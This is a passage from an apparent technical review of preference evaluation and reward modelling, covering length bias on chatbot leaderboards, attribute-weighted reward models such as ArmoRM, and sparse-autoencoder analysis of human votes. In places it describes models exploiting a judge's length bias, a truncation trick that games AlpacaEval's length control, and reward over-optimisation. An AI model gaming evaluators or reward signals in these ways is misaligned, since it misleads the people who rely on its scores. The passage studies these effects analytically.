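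Developers may have increased the effect of the judge's bias by tuning models to do well on the test. The largest falls were among openly available models trained on preferences, which tended to write long answers. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with such models having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places.

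Giving each model its own slope created a new way to cheat. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The edited answers won when they matched the baseline in length and lost when they were short, so the regression attributed the losses to length. Their win rate was 3.7% uncorrected and 25.9% length-controlled. A penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's general strength first, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

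### Loading time on SEAL Showdown

A second public leaderboard found much the same preference for length among a different group of voters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare the next answer from their current model with one from a rival. About 60% of participants had made three or fewer comparisons, and only 12.4% of prompts were about coding. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are uncorrected win rates, so part of the difference may come from stronger models writing more. (HUMAINE, a study in which the same people judged separate qualities and the whole, found that length does not win.)

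Scale AI's ranking controls for differences in token count, number of formatting elements and loading time. Unlike Arena, Scale AI describes the length feature as a plain difference, so 20 extra tokens count the same whether the shorter answer has 20 tokens or 500. Length control moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Formatting control moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often returned plain text where other models used headers and lists. With all three controls, o3 ranked ninth again.

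More surprisingly, users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they subconsciously associated the wait with deeper thought, but adds that unmeasured confounders could explain the pattern. For example, the slower answer may often have been better. Some models spend extra time reasoning before they answer, and even the same model may take longer when a question is harder or it handles the question more carefully.

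The leaderboard should remove the effect of a delay if people are simply impressed by it, but if the delay reflects useful reasoning, removing its effect takes credit away from models for that reasoning. Before any correction, Claude Opus 4.1 and its version with extended thinking tied for second place. Controlling for loading time alone put the ordinary version fourth and the thinking version seventh. This corrected ranking may understate what thinking contributes, but Scale AI's finding that thinking versions don't consistently do better also rests on direct contests between thinking and ordinary versions. In those contests, thinking helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones.

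### When length carries quality

Length poses the same problem as loading time. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better.

Suppose voters care only about how many useful points an answer makes, and each point takes one sentence. Answers also contain padding sentences. Within each model's answers, the numbers of points and padding sentences vary independently and by the same amount. An answer two sentences longer than usual then has, on average, one more point and one more padding sentence. A linear regression of appeal on length therefore gives each extra sentence half the weight of a useful point, even though voters don't care about length.

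| Model | Average points | Average padding | Average length | True lead over X | Lead after length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 2 | 8 | +2 | +1 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | −1 |

Model Y is more informative than X, and length control removes half of its lead. Model Z pads its answers without gaining votes, yet length control puts it behind X. The uncorrected ranking was right, and length control made it worse. The logistic regression for votes would behave similarly.

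If voters instead rewarded length for its own sake, the correction would be justified. But votes and word counts can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure the useful points separately and accurately. That can be hard, as Hosking and colleagues found when their crowdworkers missed most factual errors in confident answers.

The uncorrected ranking is better for finding out which model people prefer as it actually writes. The corrected ranking estimates which model people would prefer if all models wrote at the same length with the same formatting, so it is useful mainly to someone who can ask for a particular length and format. A large gap between a model's two ranks is a reason to look at its answers, but it doesn't prove that voters were fooled.

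### One weight for every prompt

Arena's overall ranking also applies the same style weights to every prompt. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' regressions, length was among voters' three favourite attributes for advice but not for exam questions. Suppose a one-unit advantage in length is worth 0.5 on advice and nothing on exam questions, with equal numbers of votes on each. A single weight would be about 0.25. The adjustment would then penalise a model for unusually long exam answers even though their length gained it no votes, and would remove only half the advantage a model gained from the length of unusually long advice.

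Ranking models separately for each kind of prompt reduces this problem if each ranking has its own style weights, as LMArena's charts of style weights by category suggest it does. Separate rankings can't remove the problem, because prompts within a category also differ. For example, coding prompts include both requests for a one-line command and requests for a complete program.

Fitting a separate length slope for each model, as AlpacaEval does, allows for the possibility that one model uses extra words well and another pads. But if a model's extra words are useful, a steep slope for that model measures its quality, and setting the length term to zero removes that quality from its score. The truncation trick also exploited the separate slopes, but to raise a model's score.

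### Testing style by experiment

LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational and said it looked forward to running randomized trials of length and formatting. Chen and colleagues also described their analysis as observational in 2025, and it is unclear whether Arena has run any such trials since.

A leaderboard could easily test how some features affect votes. It could delay answers by a random number of seconds to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of reasoning. It could also show the same answer with formatting to some voters and as plain text to others, much as Park and colleagues varied only the words that express certainty. Because lists and headers help readers find things, the formatting experiment would measure the total effect of formatting, including any real improvement in clarity.

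Length is harder to randomize, because adding sentences to an answer adds content. Researchers could add sentences that only repeat the answer, but that would show how people react to repetition. Asking a model for more detail, as Dubois and colleagues did, is closer to how answers differ in practice, but it changes both length and information.

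## Reward models rebuilt from attribute scores

A reward model can score each answer on separate attributes and combine the scores into a weighted sum that stands in for the overall verdict. If this sum predicts people's choices as well as an ordinary reward model does, developers get a model in which they can see and change how much each attribute counts. NVIDIA tuned the weights for HelpSteer2 on a benchmark. Other designs learn the weights from preference data, and some vary them with the prompt.

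### UltraFeedback's four ratings and its overall score

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 255,864 answers to 63,967 prompts from 17 models. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with all four answers to a prompt in view. In a separate step, it read each answer alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score. Every answer therefore has both attribute scores and an overall score, but both come from a language model rather than from people.

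The simplest way to recombine the ratings is to average them, which gives each attribute the same weight but can count the same fault twice. In an example from the dataset card on Hugging Face, a user wanted ideas for a family trip to Cairo with little walking for the grandparents and some adventure sports for the others. Falcon 40B suggested rafting on the Nile and diving in the Red Sea. GPT-4 gave the answer 2 for instruction following and 3 for each of the other attributes, an average of 2.75. In its written reasons, it cited the unsuitable rafting and diving under both honesty and truthfulness, and the neglected family needs under both instruction following and helpfulness.

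Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average and another on the overall score, then tested how often each predicted human choices. They also trained both models on human preferences from three of the four test sources, all except WebGPT.

| Accuracy on human choices (%) | Average of four ratings | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.2 | 62.0 |
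| OpenAI Summarization | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Stanford SHP | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| Average | 71.0 | 69.9 |

Most of the gap comes from WebGPT, where neither model had human examples. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate ratings are more precise, or that seeing four answers together made GPT-4's standards more consistent. Their experiment changed both at once, so it can't show that splitting up the judgment helped.

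Some of the overall scores were also wrong. Argilla, a data-annotation company, found answers that had the top overall score of 10 but a harshly negative critique. It had narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples when it switched to the average rating. That changed which of the four answers ranked best for about half the prompts. If the two scores were unrelated, the best answer would differ about three quarters of the time, so they agree better than chance but not closely. The 2,000 faulty examples could affect at most about 3% of the prompts, so most of the disagreement must have other causes, such as ties in the average or noise in GPT-4's ratings.

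Yet the disagreement made little difference to a model trained on the data. Argilla's Notus differed from an existing model, Zephyr, only in using the new labels. On AlpacaEval, Notus won 91.4% of its comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%, a gap within sampling error. Notus scored slightly lower than Zephyr on another chat test. Perhaps both methods usually picked a good answer, even when they picked different ones.

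### Compositional preference models

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, fitted the weights to human votes. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model reads a prompt and an answer and rates the answer from 1 to 10 on one feature, such as whether it gives enough detail. It does this for 13 features, and the answer's length makes a fourteenth.
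2. The researchers rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data.
3. A logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features finds the weights that best predict the votes. A penalty discourages large weights.

The resulting model is additive and uses the same 14 weights for every prompt. The votes came from hh-rlhf, which Sharma and colleagues also used, and from SHP, a set of preferences between replies to Reddit posts.

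Go and colleagues tested whether this model could pick good answers. A small language model, Flan-T5-Large, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the scoring model chose one. Claude 2, rather than human judges, then compared that choice with a random answer from the same 16. The table gives the share of comparisons that the chosen answer won. Go and colleagues did not report how often the model correctly predicts held-out human votes.

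| Scoring model | hh-rlhf | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, features scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Weighted sum, features scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary preference model built on Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary preference model trained on more data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

The two middle rows make the fairest comparison, because they use the same votes and the same underlying model. The weighted sum clearly scores higher on hh-rlhf, by 15 points with a standard error of about 4.5. On SHP, the difference is well within the error.

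Much of the advantage may not come from adding up attributes. Go and colleagues got a 70.7% win rate on hh-rlhf using only Flan-T5-XL's helpfulness rating, which is close to an overall judgment, and 74.2% using all 14 features. Each figure has a standard error of at least 3 points. The ordinary model trained on more data also did about as well as the best weighted sum. The advantage probably arises because a prompted language model can already recognize much of what makes an answer helpful, while an ordinary preference model has to learn it from the votes.

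The weights also depend on which model scores the features. With GPT-3.5, helpfulness had the largest weight (0.246) and readability the fourth largest (0.184). With Flan-T5-XL, helpfulness fell to ninth (0.037) and readability to last (−0.120), while attention to the user's context rose from tenth to first. The votes were the same in both cases, so these changes can't come from differences in what people wanted. The features overlap, so weight can shift from one to another, and the two models presumably differ in how well they judge each feature.

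Some of the scores are unreliable. GPT-3.5 gave a factuality score 0.28 standard deviations above average to an answer that attributed the Mona Lisa to "Gian Lorenzo da Sica in the late 18th century". A correct answer got 1.69, so the sum still favoured it, but anyone reading the scores as an explanation would think the false answer was fairly accurate.

### Resistance to over-optimisation

Every reward model overrates some answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set makes an overrated answer more likely to win, a problem known as over-optimisation. Training a language model to earn high rewards carries the same risk.

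Go and colleagues measured it by treating a separate "gold" reward model as the truth. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers and trained each type of preference model on those labels. They then used each preference model to pick the best of $n$ answers, and increased $n$. The average score a preference model gives its top answers rises with $n$. If the average gold score of those answers also rises at every step, the rank correlation between the two scores is 1.

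The ordinary preference model had a correlation of 0.665 on hh-rlhf and 0.057 on SHP, so choosing from more answers on SHP did not steadily improve the gold-standard score. The weighted sum with Flan-T5-XL had correlations of 0.926 and 0.928. The GPT-3.5 version had 0.997 and 0.981, but its test was much easier because it chose from at most 16 answers, while the others chose from up to 256.

The weighted sum has only 14 weights to fit, so it has little room to learn chance patterns in the training data. Go and colleagues also trained pairs of models on separate halves of the votes. Two weighted sums gave much more similar scores to the same answers than two ordinary models did, and they were already consistent with little more than 500 training examples. This is good evidence that the method is stable, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. The gap between a model's own score and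 the gold score still grew with $n$ for every type of model, and the gold score came from another reward model whose errors nobody corrected for.

### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that using the same weights for every prompt is too rigid, since safety should count heavily for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all for a maths problem. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts the attribute scores and then sets their weights based on the prompt.

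It starts from an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3 8B, which turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, $f(x,y)$. A linear layer $W$ converts these into 19 predicted ratings. The researchers fit $W$ by minimizing the squared error against ratings $r$ from eight datasets:

$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W^\top f(x,y) - r \big\rVert^2$$

No answer has all 19 ratings, so the error covers only the ones it has. A second, small network called the gate reads the prompt alone and outputs a weight $g_i(x)$ for each rating. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The final score is

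$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

where $r'_i$ is predicted rating $i$ after a correction for verbosity. The gate learns from about a million preference pairs, some labelled by people and some by AI, using the Bradley–Terry model with $P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta(R_A - R_B))$. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a given gap in scores matters.

ArmoRM only partly rebuilds the overall judgment from separate attributes. Its 19 ratings include all five from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback's four attributes, but also UltraFeedback's overall score and an overall quality rating from another dataset. The gate can give these two overall ratings so much weight that the named attributes have little effect on the final score.

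The verbosity correction is necessary because most of the predicted ratings rise with verbosity. Since the gate can't assign a negative weight, the total would rise with verbosity too. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each of the others:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They choose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating has zero rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Putting this into the formula for the score gives

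$$R = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\,\lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

so the charge for verbosity also changes with the prompt, according to which ratings the gate favours. As with length control on leaderboards, the correction can take away credit that wordier answers deserve. A zero correlation over the whole dataset can also hide a positive one for some kinds of prompt and a negative one for others.

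### Additive for one prompt but not across prompts

Suppose the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1 on a maths prompt, but helpfulness 0.3 and safety 0.7 on a prompt about a dangerous chemical. These weights and the two answers' scores in the table are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Total, maths prompt | Total, chemical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
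| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

An answer with A's scores wins on the maths prompt and loses on the chemical one. A fixed set of weights always gives the same winner for the same scores, so an additive model fitted to votes on both prompts would predict the wrong winner on one of them.

For any single prompt, though, ArmoRM is an ordinary additive model, so an extra point of correctness adds the same amount to the reward whether the answer is long or short. The gate's only input is the prompt. It can therefore capture interactions between an attribute and the prompt, but not between two attributes of the answer, as when readers like length in correct answers and dislike it in wrong ones. Such interactions can affect the reward only through the ratings, for instance if the predicted overall score already reflects them.

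The weights affect which preferences the model reproduces. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) used ArmoRM to rescore 500 pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected, from a version of UltraFeedback. With its usual gate, ArmoRM matched 74.6% of the labels, though it had been trained on UltraFeedback. Its safety rating alone matched 45.2%, slightly but significantly below chance. This fits the study's suggestion that the labels favour helpfulness over safety. But Cui and colleagues had not deliberately included conversations about safety in UltraFeedback, so many of the 500 prompts may have raised no safety question.

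### How much the gate adds

On RewardBench, the test NVIDIA used for HelpSteer2, ArmoRM scored well above the reward model it started from. The last column covers older preference datasets, which count half as much as each other category in the overall score.

| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
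| Its starting model, Llama 3 8B | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer2 weighted sum, Llama 3 70B | 86.3 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 66.5 |
| HelpSteer2 weighted sum, Nemotron-4 340B | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 |

Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit their design, including the gate, for the 5.4-point gain. They did not test the same 19 ratings with fixed weights, which would have shown what the gate contributes. ArmoRM also had new training data and the verbosity correction, and either could account for much of the gain. The two HelpSteer2 models use fixed weights, but they differ from ArmoRM in size, data and number of ratings.

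The gain is also uneven. ArmoRM improved most on Chat-Hard and Reasoning, but did slightly worse than the model it started from on ordinary chat and the older datasets. The HelpSteer3 paper later found that the preferred answer in RewardBench's maths questions could be identified from its formatting. The overall score is therefore weak evidence of whether prompt-dependent weights predict everyday human choices better.

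### Concept-bottleneck reward models

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) lists several weaknesses in ArmoRM. Some of its ratings are redundant, and the datasets cover some ratings better than others. Its underlying model had already been trained on some of the same preferences, and its developers never checked how accurate the individual ratings were.

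Their alternative is a concept bottleneck, a model that first predicts a set of named concepts and can use only those to make its final prediction. It has ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity, safety and readability. GPT-4o labelled which of two answers was better on each. As in ArmoRM, the prompt sets the weights:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x,y)$$

Here, however, the weights can be negative, so the model can penalize verbosity without a separate correction. Each concept score $c_k$ is a normal distribution whose variance represents the uncertainty in that score.

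Labelling every concept for every pair is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues compared ways of choosing which labels to collect. Picking the label expected to reduce the model's uncertainty the most worked best. Across five repeated runs, it improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than choosing at random.

Accuracy on the overall preferences stayed about the same whichever method they used. This is a little surprising, because if the verdict depends on the concepts, measuring the concepts better should help predict the verdict. Laguna and colleagues point to noisy or biased preference labels. Another possibility is that, because the model trained on concepts and preferences together, its "correctness" score also carried other information that helped predict the winner. Better concept labels would then make the scores easier to interpret without improving the predictions much.

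The preferences came from UltraFeedback, where an AI judged the responses, so this experiment tests how well the concepts recover an AI's judgments. It doesn't show whether the same ten concepts would recover people's judgments.

### Whether the gating weights explain a score

It is tempting to read the gate's weights as the model's reasons. If safety has 70% of the weight, safety would seem to have decided the matter. But two equally safe answers get the same safety score, so safety contributes nothing to the choice between them, however large its weight. What counts is the weight multiplied by the difference in scores:

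$$g_i(x)\,\big(r'_i(x,A) - r'_i(x,B)\big)$$

These contributions add up exactly to the difference between the two totals. On the chemical prompt in the earlier example, helpfulness contributes +0.15 in favour of A and safety contributes −0.49. The difference is therefore −0.34, so B wins.

In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested this measure on reward models with a gate and 20 "experts". Each expert is a scoring component that learns its own role from preferences instead of predicting a named attribute. Researchers work out what an expert does by looking at the pairs of answers where it seems most important. Wang, Mu and colleagues selected these pairs in three ways for one model trained on Reddit preferences. They checked how often the expert favoured the same answer as the full model, and how often removing the expert changed the full model's choice.

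| Pairs selected by | Expert agrees with the model | Removing the expert changes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gating weight | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| Difference in the expert's scores | 85.6% | 7.5% |
| Weight times difference | 93.4% | 7.9% |

The higher agreement in the last row is partly automatic, because an expert that contributes a large share of the total will usually favor the same answer as the total. Removing the expert tests its influence more directly, and the three methods hardly differ on that test. In more than nine cases out of ten, the choice stayed the same without the expert. The gating weight alone is a poor guide to which answer an expert favors, but even the better measure rarely identifies a single decisive reason.

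The model that Wang, Mu and colleagues trained to have clearer contributions predicted 68.6% of the Reddit preferences. An earlier design, which encouraged clear gating weights instead, predicted 70.4%, so making the explanations easier may have slightly reduced accuracy.

A breakdown of the final sum also doesn't explain where each attribute score came from. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined 64 components of ArmoRM's underlying network, first calculating how much each appeared to add to the score. Then, one component at a time, Nadaf replaced its activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and measured how much the score changed. The two measures were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.027. This result came from only three pairs of answers, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. It also doesn't test the gate, because the library's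 default for ArmoRM averages the 19 ratings equally. Still, it suggests that a developer who sees a high honesty score can't easily trace it back through the network to learn what it responds to.

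## Features discovered from the data instead of named in advance

In every study described so far, someone wrote a list of attributes, sometimes with a language model's help, before fitting the weights. A regression cannot give weight to a quality that is missing from its list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, derive the list from the answers themselves. Their method, WIMHF, first released in October 2025, finds the ways paired answers tend to differ, has a language model describe each one, and tests which ones predict people's votes.

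### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

WIMHF starts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's represents how they differ, but the individual numbers in the result don't correspond to anything a person could name.

A sparse autoencoder re-expresses this record as a small number of recurring patterns, called features. Its encoder turns the record into feature values, and its decoder tries to rebuild the record from those values alone:

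$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b)\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $e$ is the difference between the two embeddings, $z$ holds the feature values and $\hat{e}$ is the rebuilt difference. TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constant $b$ to make $\hat{e}$ as close to $e$ as possible.

Movva and colleagues use 32 features, of which about four are nonzero for a typical pair. With so few, the decoder can only do well if each feature captures a pattern that appears in many pairs. Feature values can be positive or negative. If answer A is a bulleted travel plan and answer B is a paragraph that asks about the user's budget, a feature for lists might be +2, a feature for clarifying questions −1.5, and most of the others zero.

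The autoencoder is trained without the votes, so it picks up differences that are large and common in the embeddings, whether or not anyone cares about them. It can miss a subtle difference that decides many votes.

The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset. Going from 32 features to 128 mostly added near-duplicates and did not improve predictions. On HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, a different embedding model or random seed gave similar features.

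### Naming the features and testing the names

To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs of answers in which the feature is strong and describes what separates the answers. It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits each description better, or neither. The researchers keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

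This test is fairly lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and a description at that level accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature. The average correlation was 0.33, though even a perfect description could not reach 1 because the marks are only +1, 0 or −1. Still, about four times as many features passed with the autoencoder as with principal component analysis, an older way of summarising data.

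The feature names are best read as rough labels, as Movva and colleagues also advise. On Reddit, the two features with the largest positive effects are "concise, direct advice" and "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote". Both could help against a poor enough alternative, but it is hard to tell from the names alone whether Reddit users like long answers.

### What a change in win rate means

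For each named feature $j$, the researchers fit a separate logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count, $\gamma$ is its weight and $\beta_j$ is the weight of the feature. To get a more readable number, they refit the model with $z_j$ replaced by 1 if answer A has more of the feature and 0 if answer B does, leaving out pairs where the feature is zero. The change in win rate is then

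$$\text{average of } \big[\sigma(\alpha + \beta_j + \gamma \ell) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma \ell)\big]$$

over the remaining pairs. It compares having more of the feature than the rival with having less, at the same difference in length.

In LMArena's votes, refusing the user's request has a change in win rate of −31 points. This is the difference between the win rates of the answer that refuses more and its rival, not a fall from 50% to 19%. Because the researchers shuffled the order of the answers, the two rates are about equally far from 50%, so the answer that refuses more wins roughly 34.5% of the time and its rival 65.5%.

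Even this probably understates the penalty for an outright refusal. The feature is active in 16% of the Arena pairs, but only 8.8% of the pairs contain an explicit refusal, so at least 45% of the active pairs involve something milder. Pasch, who classified refusals directly, found steeper losses.

These effects can't be added, because each regression contains only one feature besides length. Arena voters also marked down cautious, noncommittal framing (−21), which presumably overlaps with refusing.

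The regressions also don't account for which language model wrote each answer. Headings, lists and bold text are associated with +19 points on Arena at equal length, whereas LMSYS found small weights for formatting in a regression that gave every language model its own score. The samples and units differ, but some of the 19 points may arise because stronger models format more heavily. Movva and colleagues say that their effects are correlations and may not be causal.

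### What a dataset can measure and what its annotators prefer

The table shows the feature with the largest effect in each of the seven datasets. Community Alignment contains votes from people in five countries, PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and Tulu 3 is a mixture used to train an open model.

| Dataset | Named features that predict votes | Feature with the largest effect | Change in win rate (points) |
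|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 of 22 | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | 29 of 31 | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | 15 of 24 | Goes along with violent or illegal requests (tied with others) | −14 |
| PRISM | 13 of 23 | Gives an informative answer of several sentences | +44 |
| Reddit | 12 of 25 | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7 of 16 | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
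| Tulu 3 | 15 of 19 | Uses coherent, fluent language | +43 |

Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences, which such a list mixes. Measurable preferences are the ways in which the paired answers differ, and researchers can study them before collecting any votes. Expressed preferences are the differences that predict the votes. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, we can't tell from the votes whether people would have preferred a religious answer.

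PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about their values, but the features discovered in the two datasets differ. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and its features are largely about tone and whether the model engages at all with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately diverse values. Its features concern content, such as luxury, community ties or environmental sustainability, and the style varies less.

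The distinction matters for reading any weight near zero, such as the one for harmfulness, which was rare in Hosking and colleagues' outputs.

The way the answers were produced can also create an effect that looks like a value judgment. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability do 34 points worse, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one published example, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer opens with the importance of sustainable fashion. The annotators probably disliked this because it was irrelevant. Their values also seem to matter, since the size of the effect varied significantly with their politics and country. A reward model trained on these votes might learn to give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability, even when the user asks about it.

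### One feature, opposite effects

A feature can make an answer more likely to be preferred in one dataset and less likely in another. Arena voters disfavor refusals, whereas HH-RLHF's annotators have a 14-point preference for answers that deflect violent or illegal requests.

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features with similar names may measure slightly different things. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues wrote 12 general descriptions and used GPT-5 mini to apply them to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised it on Arena but had the largest negative effect of the 12 on PRISM. A critical stance that stresses harms raised the win rate on Reddit and lowered it on Community Alignment.

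The comparison shows that a weight estimated on one dataset may have the wrong sign on another. Developers often train a model on a mix of datasets, where opposite effects may partly cancel. The comparison can't show what reverses the preference, because the datasets differ in their voters, prompts, instructions and answers.

### How well the features predict votes

The researchers fitted one logistic regression on all the features and compared its AUC with that of a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. They also fitted a regression on the embedding difference before the autoencoder compresses it.

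| AUC | Autoencoder features | Full embedding difference | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

The 32 features do nearly as well as the reward model on Arena, but on HH-RLHF they achieve only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. About two thirds of the average gap exists before the autoencoder is applied, so we can't tell from the gap alone how much of it comes from adding up separate features.

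Embeddings probably don't capture correctness, since a right and a wrong answer to the same sum can have almost the same embedding. For that reason, and because correctness might dominate the votes, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how people weigh accuracy against style, the trade-off that worried Hosking and colleagues.

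The features also reflect only the answers, not the prompt. Adding the prompt's embedding barely helped on average, though letting it interact with the answers' embeddings raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

Using the votes to find the features would improve prediction, but apparently fewer of the features would be readable. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* applied the WIMHF autoencoder to the verdicts of three LLM judges. The features predicted the verdicts with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66, and 18 of the 32 had a description that passed a test like the one above. Features taken from a neural network trained on the verdicts reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of 32 had a usable description. The network was also given the prompts, which may explain part of its advantage.

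### Do the features match people's own reasons?

Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, but WIMHF does not use these explanations. Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 compare 5,000 of them with the four features active in each pair. At least one feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. One annotator chose a cycling route because "the list format" made it easier to follow, and the strongest feature for that pair was the use of lists.

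This is good evidence that the features capture differences people notice, but weaker evidence about what people prefer, because the check ignored direction. For example, an annotator who praised the discussion of AI would match a feature called "does not discuss AI". An annotator's stated reasons may also differ from what caused the choice, as with the explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference.

The researchers also compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that asks a language model to propose principles behind individual votes and then groups those principles. They took each method's top ten features on each of five datasets. Of these 50 features, 43 significantly predicted votes for WIMHF, compared with 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method tended to find broad principles, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and it missed the preference for unsafe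 answers on Arena, but it did at least as well as WIMHF on PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Reversing votes that reward unsafe answers

Once a feature has a name, a developer can find the votes behind it and change them. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal became the preferred answer, and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its scores on other subjects changed by no more than the margin of error.

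The same edit moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

After such an edit, the data reflect what the researchers think voters should have wanted instead of what they did want. That may be the right target for safety, but it needs a separate argument. Some of the refusals are also debatable. In one published example, a user asks for a mock interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints at having eaten the other passengers, and a reader could reasonably think that refusing was the worse answer.

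### Shared weights and individual weights

Community Alignment records who cast each vote, so Movva and colleagues let the weight of feature $j$ vary between annotators, with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$. Using prose instead of lists was by far the most divisive feature, with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose, although the average annotator prefers lists.

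They then gave each frequent annotator a personal weight on this one feature and left the others fixed. Learning that weight from 16 of a person's conversations raised the AUC on their other votes by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but a developer can see exactly which preference the model is adapting to, and can personalise layout without also tailoring responses to the person's politics.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for individual preferences more broadly and found no reliable gain. Their model gives person $u$ the reward

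$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

where $e(x,y)$ is a reward model's internal representation of prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and the columns of $V$ are a few directions that everyone shares. The weights $\bar{w}$ are common to the whole population, and $\delta_u$ is the person's departure from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero shows how much the individual part contributes.

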